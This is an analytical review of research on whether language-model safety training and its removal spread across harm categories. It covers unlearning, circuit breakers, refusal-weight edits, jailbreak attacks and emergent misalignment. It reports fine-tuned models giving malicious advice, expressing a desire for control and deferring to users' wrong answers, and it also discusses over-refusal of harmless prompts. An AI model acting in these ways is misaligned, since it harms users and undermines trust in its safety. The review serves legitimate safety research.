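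The baseline makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be in practice, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned even the undefended model on the ordinary conversations, which can weaken a model's existing safety training. Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse nearly 30% of the alarming-sounding but harmless questions in XSTest. Circuit breakers gave similar protection with a refusal rate of only 5.2%, so a model can be protected against unseen requests without refusing so many harmless ones.

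Refusal fine-tuning did poorly because the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which were absent from the training data, and not because it failed to generalise across harms. The fine-tuned Llama did just as badly on the requests it had trained on, where manual jailbreaks succeeded 56.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that wrapping a request in a jailbreak greatly changes how the model represents the prompt, so a model that has learned to spot harmful prompts can miss it. Unlearning, they say, acts on the harmful answer, which stays much the same whichever jailbreak produces it.

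Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, supports this account. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen requests rose from 1.7 to about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning, but only to 1.74 after refusal fine-tuning. Safe Unlearning had therefore made the harmful answers themselves extremely unlikely, as well as teaching the model to refuse.

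### Unseen requests are not unseen categories

The experiment tested whether training on 100 assorted harms protects against 100 others of the same kinds. This is less demanding than the study's title suggests, which is that a model learned about theft and became safe on bombs. Because the requests were split at random, the model almost certainly trained on some examples of every major kind of harm in HarmBench. If a category contributed 20 of the 200 requests, the chance that none of them landed in the training half would be less than one in a million.

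That result is still useful because it shows that a model doesn't need to be trained on every harmful request, which any workable safety training depends on. But all three views predict this result. A model with separate mechanisms for malware and hate speech would also do well if its training included some of each.

In a second, more direct test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the Llama model that had unlearned HarmBench answers on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with 16 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. They used 15 requests from each category, 240 in all, and attacked the model with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply.

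Protection was uneven. Many of the failures in discrimination, child harm and hate involved implicit harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. In operational misuse, violence and extremism, privacy, and sexual content, failures often involved requests that are harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. For example, someone may want to build a chemical sprayer for gardening or for an attack, and some policies would allow a dating script for young adults while others would not.

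The PAIR attacks had also exposed a weakness in handling requests for persuasive writing. Two sets of instructions for a pipe bomb share most of their materials and steps, so unlearning one makes the model less likely to produce the other. But two articles that deny the scale of the Armenian genocide can use entirely different arguments. Zhang and colleagues call such knowledge dispersed, and found that unlearning had trouble removing it.

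These failures are hard to explain on the one-concept view, because a model that had lost a general ability to produce harm should also have lost the ability to write propaganda. However, some of them may not be failures of transfer. If reasonable people disagree about whether a chemical sprayer is harmful, a model can answer the request without failing to recognize harm. A success rate measured after unlearning also doesn't show how much protection spread to a category, because the model may have been much more willing to answer requests in some categories before unlearning. And with 15 requests per category, each answer changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. The test is better evidence about which sorts of request a model still answers after unlearning than about the boundaries between categories.

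### Why forgetting one answer affects another

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes for the ripple effect, and they fit different views. One is that the model represents harmful answers as a group. The researchers fed answers to the original Llama with the request left blank, took the last-layer activations at the final token, and plotted them in two dimensions. Harmful answers formed a cluster separate from harmless ones. Training that makes some answers in that cluster less likely may also make neighbouring answers less likely. This cause would fit either the one-concept view or the shared-core view.

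But the plot is weak evidence for a concept of harm. The harmless answers were replies to harmless requests, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in harm. The plotting method, t-SNE, is designed to keep similar points close together but distorts larger distances, so it can't show how similar theft and bomb-making are. The researchers also didn't change the clustering to see whether the ripple effect changed with it.

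The other proposed cause is shared text. Harmful answers often begin with phrases such as "Here's a plan", and unlearning makes such openings less likely in response to harmful requests of any kind. The surface-cue view would predict this. For one request to sabotage a high-security laboratory, the probability that Llama would start its answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to about one in 60 billion.

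Some of the shared text is practical advice, not just style. A training answer about buying a handgun illegally and a test answer about getting a bomb through airport security both recommend a false ID. Forgetting this step would make the model less useful for both crimes, even if it had no general concept of harm. Many crimes require knowing how to avoid the police or hide one's identity, but insulting someone doesn't. This could explain why unlearning spreads well among crimes and poorly to biased or persuasive writing.

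Shared phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the model can still produce them. When asked about business etiquette in Japan, Llama began its answer with "Here" with a probability of 0.934 before unlearning and 0.928 after. Whether the model uses the phrase therefore depends on something about the request. That could be its harmfulness or its form, since the laboratory request was a command and the etiquette request was a question.

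Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 harmless questions on topics close to the unlearned material, such as how cash machines work, and Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them. The examples they print are again questions, while the original harmful requests are commands. Testing harmless commands on the same topics would show whether the model is responding to harm or to sentence form. The refusals on XSTest suggest that alarming words, at least, help trigger refusals.

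### Training on one category at a time

A stricter test trains a model on one category and leaves out the rest. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with the method that performed so well in the ripple-effect study. They train a copy of the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the loss is

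$$L = c_s \max\!\big(0, \cos(a_{\text{old}}(x_s), a_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\|a_{\text{old}}(x_r) - a_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|$$

where $a$ stands for the activations at chosen layers. The harmful text stops contributing once its new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, while the second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. The coefficient $c_s$ shrinks during training and $c_r$ grows, so the method first disrupts harmful processing and then concentrates on preserving everything else. A model trained this way often starts a harmful answer under attack and then drifts into nonsense.

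In one experiment, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Of the 36 results, 30 are for categories the model was not trained on. Each result is the average success rate of six attacks, including prefilling and an attack that steers the model away from refusal.

Each Llama-3-8B model strongly resisted attacks in the category it was trained on. How well it resisted attacks in other categories depended largely on how close those categories were to its training data. Training on a broad category, "Harmful and Illegal Activities", protected against attacks in other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

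The pattern is hard to reconcile with the simplest one-concept view, in which cybercrime examples should engage the same mechanism as any others. It fits the shared-core view, especially the version in which related harms have parts in common. It is also consistent with the surface-cue view, because answers about cybercrime are full of code and technical terms that answers about other harms lack. The experiment doesn't distinguish similarity in meaning from similarity in wording.

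Part of the broad category's advantage may also come from its overlap with other categories. Many cybercrimes are illegal activities, so a model trained on illegal activities may have seen some cybercrime already. Orgad and colleagues screened out such examples in their pruning study, but Zou and colleagues describe no such screening. A broad category is also likely to contain more varied examples, and variety may help however the model represents harm. Removing the overlaps and then drawing equal numbers of examples from each category would make the comparison fairer.

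Zou and colleagues ran the same experiment on Mistral-7B and found its protection "relatively robust" to a change of category. They note that Mistral, unlike Llama, has no trained refusal mechanism. Protection therefore seems to spread more readily in the model without refusal training. A one-concept theorist might expect the opposite, arguing that developers link the categories by teaching models to refuse all of them. The two models come from different companies and differ in too many respects to settle the question. Training the same base model with and without refusals, then repeating the six-category experiment on both, would test it.

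Most developers train on many harms, and then users find one that the training missed. Training on five categories and testing on the sixth would match that situation better than this experiment does. It would probably also give more encouraging results, because the sixth category would usually resemble at least one of the other five. Reporting the result for each left-out category would show which harms are too unlike the others and need their own training examples.

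### Editing the weights for one category

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, test a method called C-Δθ, which is meant to make a model refuse one category of request more often by changing only the weights that matter for refusing it. They built separate edits for crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content in six models from the Llama and Gemma families.

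The researchers first find those weights. They take harmful prompts from one category and append either the start of a refusal, such as "I can't assist with that", or the start of a compliant answer. They then estimate how much each output channel in the model's feed-forward layers contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next, and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, which contain less than 5% of the model's parameters.

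Next, they fine-tune two copies of the model, letting only the selected weights change. One copy learns to start its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to start with compliance. The edit is the difference between the two, scaled and added to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

Subtracting the compliant copy removes changes common to both copies, such as adaptation to the prompts' topic. The remaining changes should mostly concern the choice between refusing and complying.

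Kasliwal and colleagues compared the C-Δθ edit with conditional steering, which adds a refusal direction to the activations only when a detector flags the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly equal for crime. The edit raised refusals of crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6% and refused 2.6% of harmless prompts, while conditional steering reached 81.8% and 1.8%. On Gemma-3-4B, the edit did much better, refusing 90.8% of crime prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones, compared with 78.4% and 19.4% for conditional steering. The weakness of conditional steering was its detector. On Llama-3.2-1B, conditional steering for crime gave exactly the same results as steering without a detector, including refusing 48.6% of harmless prompts.

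So an edit to a small part of the weights can separate crime from harmless prompts. To test whether it can also separate crime from other harms, the researchers ran each edited model on SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark with 440 requests in 44 categories, which they grouped to match their own five.

*Refusal rate on SORRY-Bench for Llama-3.1-8B (%), Kasliwal and colleagues*

| Edit built from | Crime requests | Hate and related | Health requests | Legal and related | Sexual and related |
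|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.3 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Crime | 98.3 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Hate | 95.6 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Health | 96.7 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Legal | 98.9 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Sexual | 98.9 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Every edit raised refusals in every group. The edits were not especially effective on the categories they targeted, and the hate edit was the least effective of the five on hate. The same was true on Gemma-3-4B, where the hate edit raised refusals of hate from 65.0% to 83.8% and the other edits raised them to between 86.2% and 93.8%. Spillover on Gemma was otherwise less even. The crime edit raised refusals of legal requests from 30% to 95%, but the hate edit raised them only to 55%.

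If crime and hate each had a large category-specific part, the product of the two spillover ratios between them should be below 1. When every answer that isn't a refusal is counted as harmful, the crime edit on Llama cut harmful answers by 85% on crime and 79% on hate, and the hate edit cut them by 62% on crime and 42% on hate. The ratios are 0.92 and 1.49, so their product is about 1.4. This gives no sign of category-specific parts, though the rates are close to their ceiling and the product is imprecise. Some test groups are also very small, with only 10 requests for health, and a few SORRY-Bench categories belong to more than one group.

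The selected channels also overlapped heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, each category had 25,395 selected channels out of 126,976. The Jaccard index between any two sets ranged from 0.540 to 0.609, averaging 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for two random sets of that size. At the average, two categories share about 18,500 channels, or 73% of each set. Health and legal overlapped most, followed by crime and hate. These pairs match the two clusters that Eswar and colleagues found, but the differences between pairs are small.

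### Shared harm or a readier refusal

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a substantially shared set of weights. It doesn't follow that the categories share a representation of harm, because the researchers selected channels by comparing refusals with compliance, using the same stock phrases for every category. As with the single refusal direction, separate detectors for crime and hate could feed the same refusal channels. Running the same comparison on harmless prompts would show how much of the 73% is related to harm.

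Some of the training prompts are harmless, which is a further reason for doubt. The printed example for health asks for three words about feeling unwell, and the one for legal advice asks for three terms that define a court verdict. Yet the edit built from health prompts raised Llama's refusal rate to 96.7% on crime and 95.0% on hate, about as high as the edit built from crime prompts did. If a model learns to refuse prompts like these and then refuses more requests for help with crime, the likelier explanation is that it has become more ready to refuse in general.

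The low refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't rule out the possibility that the model has simply become more likely to refuse. Suppose a model scores each prompt for how objectionable it looks and refuses anything above 6. A typical crime prompt scores 7, a hate prompt 5, and a request for adjectives to describe a day 1. An edit that lowers the threshold to 4.5 makes the model refuse the hate prompt but still answer the request for adjectives. Such an edit could produce spillover across the whole matrix of harm categories without changing how the model scores any prompt.

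Even under this explanation, the model must have put different harms on something like a common scale before the edit, which favours some sharing. That scale could measure either harm or alarming wording. The harmless test prompts are too easy to settle which, because the one the researchers print is the request for adjectives. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, would be closer to the refusal threshold, and how many of them the edited models refused would show how far the edits had lowered it.

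A further control weakens the case that shared channels explain the spillover. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edits using the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, these edits were much less effective in most categories. On Gemma-3-4B, they worked nearly as well, raising refusals of hate to 87.0%, compared with 91.0% for the original edit, and refusals of sexual content to 70.6%, compared with 74.2%. In that model, at least, training can add refusals almost anywhere in the feed-forward layers. An edit might therefore spread to other categories whether or not it uses channels that those categories share.

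Results from merging edits hint that they aren't interchangeable. To merge two edits, the researchers average them wherever both changed a weight, and halve the change where only one did, so merging two identical edits would leave the effect intact. On Llama-3.2-3B, refusals of sexual content fell from 51.8% with the sexual edit alone to 32.6% after it was merged with the health edit, and refusals of health requests fell from 35.8% with the health edit alone to 28.6%. Merging the crime and hate edits caused smaller losses, from 81.2% to 80.6% on crime and from 88.2% to 82.0% on hate. These results fit a shared core with category-specific parts, and they fit crime being closer to hate than health is to sexual content. Some of the losses could also come from differences in the edits' strength, since averaging a strong edit with a weak one dilutes the strong one.

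### Forgetting everything except one subject

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about generalisation in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They argue that lists of harmful examples can never cover enough harms, and that existing methods generalise too poorly from such lists to fill the gaps. They propose specifying what a model should keep, such as the ability to answer medical questions, and making it forget everything else.

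The model generates its own varied text, and training makes that text less likely while making the text in a medical dataset more likely:

$$L = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Minimising the first term pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability, so its output outside medicine becomes random. A separate rule detects the random output and replaces it with a fixed refusal.

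As a comparison for Exclusive Unlearning, Sasaki and colleagues trained four small Llama and OLMo models with ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, then tested them on harmful questions from two other collections. The models gave no harmful answers to the plain questions, but they gave harmful answers to between 21% and 42% of the same questions inside jailbreaks. With Exclusive Unlearning, that figure was at most 0.3%.

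This supports a narrower conclusion than Sasaki and colleagues draw. Ordinary unlearning handled new questions perfectly but failed when their wording changed, so they measured a weakness in generalising to jailbreaks, not to new kinds of harm. They did not hold out any category, and 40,000 examples probably cover most familiar harms. Even the good result on plain questions is modest, because models trained only on the medical data answered at most about 19% of them.

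The failure under jailbreaks conflicts with the ripple-effect study, in which 100 examples were enough to defeat nearly all the manual jailbreaks. Differences between the unlearning methods may explain the conflict. Sasaki and colleagues' version lowers the probability of harmful text directly, with a loss that never levels off, and includes no written refusals. Their models also trained on medical data instead of general conversation. Performance varied widely even among methods meant to generalise better. Eraser, for example, allowed less than 1% of jailbreaks to succeed on Llama-3.2-3B but more than 40% on OLMo-2-7B. Given this variation between methods and models, a single success or failure is weak evidence on whether harm is one concept.

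Exclusive Unlearning avoids relying on spillover between harms, but after it was applied, OLMo-2-7B solved only 0.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 71%. The protection was also easy to weaken, since fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions brought the attack success rate back up to about 40%.

It is unclear how well this approach would protect against each category of harm. Sasaki and colleagues plotted the model's activations and found that harmful questions lay far from the medical ones. They say this is why the model so reliably forgot how to answer the harmful questions. The model could still answer some everyday questions about health and biology, which lay close to the medical data. A request for help with an undetectable poisoning is both harmful and medical, so the model might remain able to answer it too.

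## Whether damage in one category spreads to others

Kasliwal and colleagues raised refusals in every category by editing models' weights, but refusal rates were already so high that differences between categories were hard to see. Removing refusals leaves more room for differences to show. Each view predicts the same pattern for damage as for protection, so if a model relies on one concept of harm, damaging its refusals of cyberattack requests should weaken its other refusals to a similar degree.

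### Weakening refusal in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq and colleagues at Amazon ran this test on two chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They targeted two domains, cybersecurity and safety, meaning physical safety. For each domain, they collected each model's own refusals and trained it to make them less likely. The training objective has the same form as the unlearning loss in the ripple-effect study, but it suppresses refusals instead of harmful answers, and the training data contain no harmful answers. The researchers chose a checkpoint at which general knowledge had barely declined, then measured refusals in seven domains.

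*Refusal scores for Mistral-7B (%) and relative change, Mushtaq and colleagues*

| Domain tested | Before | After cybersecurity intervention | Change | After safety intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | −91% | 10.0 | −85% |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | −32% | 36.6 | −61% |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | −2% | 39.5 | −59% |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1% | 96.5 | −3.5% |
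| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | −14% | 16.7 | −64% |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 0% | 9.5 | −66% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | +4% | 16.7 | −27% |

Mushtaq and colleagues call the losses outside the target domain emergent misalignment. The term usually refers to a model that volunteers malicious behaviour, but most of these scores show only that the model stopped refusing. For example, they print a reply to a request about a nail bomb that counts as a lost refusal, even though the model confuses the weapon with nail polish remover and presents it as a fun craft project.

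### Why the damage went mostly one way

Weakening Mistral's safety refusals removed 85% of its cybersecurity refusals, while weakening its cybersecurity refusals removed only 32% of its safety refusals. The spillover ratios are 1.39 and 0.35, and their product is about 0.49. If harmlessness were a single concept, the product should be 1.

The bias results are even harder to explain with a single concept. After the safety intervention, bias and safety fell by nearly the same proportion, 59% and 61%. If both depended on one concept, they should also have fallen by similar proportions after the cybersecurity intervention, but safety fell by 32% and bias by 2%.

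A defender of the one-concept view could answer that both interventions raise the harm score at which the model refuses, and that the safety intervention raises it more. If cybersecurity requests score just above the old threshold, either intervention will eliminate nearly all of those refusals. (The difference between 6% and 10% is within sampling error for 100 test prompts.) If bias questions score far above the old threshold, only the safety intervention will raise it enough to affect them.

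This explains much of the table but does not easily explain the privacy result. Mistral refused only 28% of privacy requests to begin with, so many of them presumably scored near the threshold. Yet a threshold rise large enough to remove nine-tenths of cybersecurity refusals left the privacy refusal rate unchanged. This explanation holds only if the few privacy requests that the model refused all scored unusually high.

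Unequal baselines help explain why the safety intervention lowered the refusal percentage more in cybersecurity than in safety, its target. Before the intervention, Mistral refused about 16 safety requests for every one it answered, but only about 2 cybersecurity requests for every one it answered. The intervention cut the first ratio 27-fold and the second 18-fold, so measured by odds, it damaged safety more than cybersecurity. The bias results still don't fit a single concept on this measure, since the odds of refusing a bias request fell by a factor of 1.6 after the cybersecurity intervention and 42 after the safety one.

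The difference in breadth between the two prompt sets is a more serious problem for interpreting the asymmetry. The cybersecurity prompts, for both training and testing, came from a single benchmark, CyberSecEval. The safety prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests, from which GPT-3.5 picked the ones about physical safety. GPT-3.5 had to assign each prompt to exactly one domain, so a request involving both physical danger and hacking could have ended up in the safety set. Mushtaq and colleagues describe no screening for such overlaps.

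A model can stop refusing one kind of cyberattack prompt by learning an exception for that kind, without changing its representation of harm. A narrow exception can't cover a set of prompts that ranges from bomb-making to whether to step in front of a truck, so the easiest change may be to refuse less in general. The asymmetry could therefore arise even in a model with a single concept of harm. Zou and colleagues saw a similar advantage for broad sets when they trained models to resist attacks.

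The bias score also measures something different from the others. Each of its 200 test questions describes two people of different religions and asks which of them did something wrong, but gives too little information to tell, so the correct answer is that nobody can know. The judge model checked replies to these questions for bias, and replies to the toxicity questions for toxicity, rather than checking for refusals. The 59% fall in the bias score means that biased replies rose from 3.5% to 60.5%. Training that discourages a model from deflecting questions might just teach it to name somebody. Testing the model on equally ambiguous but harmless questions, such as which of two friends arrived first, would show whether it had become more prejudiced or only more willing to guess.

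### The second model

On Qwen, the cybersecurity intervention was almost confined to its target. Cybersecurity refusals fell by 89%, from 93% to 10%, while safety refusals fell by only 7%, from 98% to 91%. Bias refusals fell by 5.5%, and refusals of toxicity, privacy, medical and legal requests did not change. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the effect on safety as similar to Mistral's. This overstates it, because the 7-point drop is less than half the 15-point change they use to mark notable spillover. Outside cybersecurity, sensitive content had the largest relative drop in refusals, from 35% to about 25%.

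Qwen's results are also harder to explain by a general rise in the refusal threshold. Cybersecurity and safety refusals both started above 90%, so such a rise should not have removed almost all of one and almost none of the other.

The damage from the safety intervention spread much further. Refusals fell by 81% for safety requests, 86% for cybersecurity, 80% for sensitive content, 38% for bias, 29% for toxicity, 22% for privacy, and 20% for medical and legal requests. Refusals of harmless questions with alarming wording also fell by 80%, from 51.5% to 10.5%. The damage in Qwen therefore affected needless refusals about as much as justified ones. On Mistral, refusals of these harmless questions fell by only 18%.

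Comparing Qwen's two interventions is risky because the training methods differed. For cybersecurity, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. For safety, this didn't work, because Qwen began to refuse in computer code. When asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a function that returned "False". When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it responded with the error page that websites show to visitors who lack permission. The training had made the usual wording of a refusal unlikely without changing the answer, so the researchers retrained all of Qwen's weights. Some of the wider damage could come from the change of method.

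Mistral's asymmetry can't have this cause, since both interventions on it used the small set of added weights. The asymmetry also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on harmful answers instead of unlearning its refusals. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity lowered safety refusals by 20%, while fine-tuning on safety lowered cybersecurity refusals by 75%.

### Repairing the other domains

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety intervention while also training the model on examples of refusals in the other domains, mixed with ordinary Alpaca instructions. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, from 10% to 69.5%. Its bias score rose from 39.5% to 56.5%, regaining less than a third of what it had lost, and privacy rose only from 9.5% to 18%. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55% and the bias score to 70%, but privacy did not recover at all.

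The same examples worked better alongside fine-tuning on harmful answers. Mistral then refused 99% of cybersecurity requests and scored 96% on bias, but refused only 28% of safety requests. So a model can keep its refusals in most domains after losing them in one, and no single mechanism forces them all to fail together. This does not show that the domains were separate beforehand, because the repair examples may have taught the model a list of topics to refuse. Leaving one domain out of those examples would have helped test this, since if refusals in that domain recovered along with the rest, the repair would have restored something general.

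### Similarity in an early layer

To explain which domains were damaged, Mushtaq and colleagues examined the models' layer 5 activations before any intervention. Using 200 prompts from each domain, they found the direction along which that domain's activations varied most, then measured how closely other domains' activations aligned with it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction aligned most closely with the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other domains. The damage had followed roughly the same pattern.

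This is suggestive, but the comparison covers only two interventions, and the study reports no correlation coefficient. Toxicity does not fit well, since it overlapped with safety but fell by only 3.5% on Mistral. The method also uses no harmless prompts for comparison, so the direction of greatest variation among safety prompts may not represent harm at all. It could separate questions from commands, or bombs from traffic accidents. The choice of layer came from earlier work on refusal, and the study did not test whether changing the similarity changes the damage. A causal test would alter the overlap between two domains at that layer, then repeat the unlearning.

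### Bad advice that spreads beyond its subject

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered the effect that "emergent misalignment" usually refers to. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure programs, it began giving malicious replies to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and measured what kind of misbehaviour each training set produced (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

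Researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. One copy, trained on bad advice about cars, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. All eight fields produced a similar amount of misalignment. This is hard to explain in terms of harm categories, because wrong answers in mathematics don't belong to any of them.

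The kinds of misbehaviour were less uniform. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtle mistakes also recommended illegal actions less often than those trained on obvious ones. Damage therefore spread everywhere but unevenly, as it might if harmlessness had a shared core and parts specific to each kind of harm. However, the code data was generated differently from the advice data, so the distinctive pattern in the code-trained models may have little to do with code itself.

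Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find the features whose activity rose most after the bad training. They steered GPT-4o with 1,000 of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

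The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training on bad answers makes an unpleasant or sarcastic character more active, because such a character would be likely to give them. The model then shows that character's other habits on other subjects too.

### The kind of task matters more than the subject

Harm categories differ in the task requested as well as in subject. Malware requests are usually for code, hate speech requests for a post or a joke, and physical danger requests for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated subject from task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on misaligned answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested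 it on all of them.

Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, and usually did worse at tutoring than at any other task. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both can tell the user directly what to do.

Some prompts leave little room for misbehaviour. A model can recommend a ruinous investment in fluent, sensible-sounding prose, but it can hardly give a harmful summary of a mathematical passage without writing nonsense. A judge model rated how much room for misbehaviour each prompt left, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. This could explain why some tasks show less misalignment than others regardless of the training, but not why the worst results usually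 came when the training and test tasks matched.

The same pattern appeared in a setting that involved no harm. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each sequence had a "domain", which determined which items could appear, and a "task", which determined which of them formed the answer. Every task had two acceptable answers, for example the last item or the first. The researchers called one aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was better. After the model was trained to give the misaligned answer for one domain and task, it also gave that answer in other domains when the task was the same. Changing the task sharply reduced this transfer, even between similar domains.

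Orderly spillover can therefore arise from how a model learns tasks, even if the model has no representation of harm. This may also help explain the asymmetry in Mistral. The cybersecurity prompts all came from one benchmark and probably involve similar tasks, while the safety prompts came from several collections and probably involve more varied ones. A transfer matrix meant to compare harms should hold the task constant, for instance by asking for advice in every category.

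The analogy is limited because Askin and colleagues trained models to give bad answers to innocent questions, not to stop refusing harmful requests. In their experiments, repair also followed a different pattern from damage. Good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. Mushtaq and colleagues achieved only partial repairs, which varied across domains even when they used examples from every domain.

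Another experiment is evidence against the idea that misalignment spreads through wording. Askin and colleagues trained an aligned student model on a misaligned teacher's predictions for harmless prompts. With the same teacher, changing the prompts, for example to mathematics problems, changed how much misalignment the student acquired. But the student was still most misaligned on the tasks and subjects where the teacher was. Mathematics problems contain no alarming vocabulary for the student to pick up, so this pattern must have come from the teacher's predictions.

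### Weights behind the spread

Pruning offers a more direct test of whether bad training in different fields works through the same parts of a model. Orgad and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each field, they looked for the weights that supported the fine-tuned model's bad answers, deleted those weights from the original model, and then trained it on the bad advice. They counted a reply as emergent misalignment only if it fell outside the field of training.

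Deleting the weights reduced misalignment in all three fields. In most cases, deleting weights found in one field also reduced the misalignment that followed training in another, while deleting random weights did not. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the field they trained on, so the deletion mainly reduced the spread of misalignment beyond that field. This is good evidence that different kinds of bad training cause general misbehaviour through a shared mechanism.

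All three datasets consist of advice, so the shared weights may matter only for bad advice rather than for misbehaviour in general. Evidence from Askin and colleagues suggests that misalignment spreads between subjects most easily when the task stays the same. Repeating the pruning experiment with advice, summaries and code would show whether the weights also matter for misbehaviour in other tasks.

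As a control in the same experiment, Orgad and colleagues also deleted the weights that models use to write malware, hate speech and other harmful answers on request. In an earlier version of the study, they had proposed that the mechanism shared by these harms could explain emergent misalignment. In the later version, they report that deleting its weights does not reduce emergent misalignment, and they treat the two as distinct problems. If a single concept of harm governed all bad behaviour, the two should be connected.

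### A persona or a concept of harm

On the persona reading, training on bad car advice can lead a model to suggest bank robbery because the model learns to imitate a reckless or cynical adviser. Such a person would give bad answers about cars, money and medicine, so the model needs no internal category of harm. The pruning control supports this reading, as does the effect of training on wrong mathematics. Emergent misalignment also appears not to require safety training. When the OpenAI researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't depend on the compact harm mechanism that, according to Orgad and colleagues, alignment training creates.

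Reasoning models provide more literal evidence. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, then read the reasoning it wrote before replying. The model often referred to its role as ChatGPT before this training, but afterward it sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The character features do not all produce the same behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature. Several overlapping characters fit these results better than a single scale of harmfulness. This is evidence against equating the persona with the concept of harm, even though a toxic character does harmful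 things.

The persona reading explains less about the experiment on lost refusals. The training removed refusals from Mistral and Qwen without showing them the speech of a malicious character, and a model that cheerfully misunderstands a question about a bomb doesn't sound like a villain. It might be playing an assistant who never refuses. This character would comply in every domain, which fits the wide damage from the safety intervention but not the narrow damage from the cybersecurity one. Researchers could test this by measuring the persona features before and after refusal unlearning. If a villainous feature stayed inactive while refusals dropped sharply across the domains, the two kinds of spillover would need separate explanations.

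### Why training spreads traits it does not target

Both readings assume that training can strengthen something nobody asked for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery or malice, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

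$$\Delta \bar{s} = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

The second term is zero for any trait that an observer can judge from the text alone, because a malicious answer is malicious whichever version of the model writes it. Only the covariance remains, and it is positive when training favours answers with the trait.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sarcastic, and a training step makes those answers 1.3 times as likely on average. Sarcastic answers then make up $0.2 \times 1.3 = 26\%$ of all answers. The covariance is 0.06, which equals the rise from 0.20 to 0.26. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure sarcasm, as long as sarcastic answers tend to score well for some other reason.

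Soubki and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small Qwen model for correct arithmetic when each prompt included a user's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The equation closely matched this change. The researchers propose the same process as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, though their experiments tested arithmetic, not harm.

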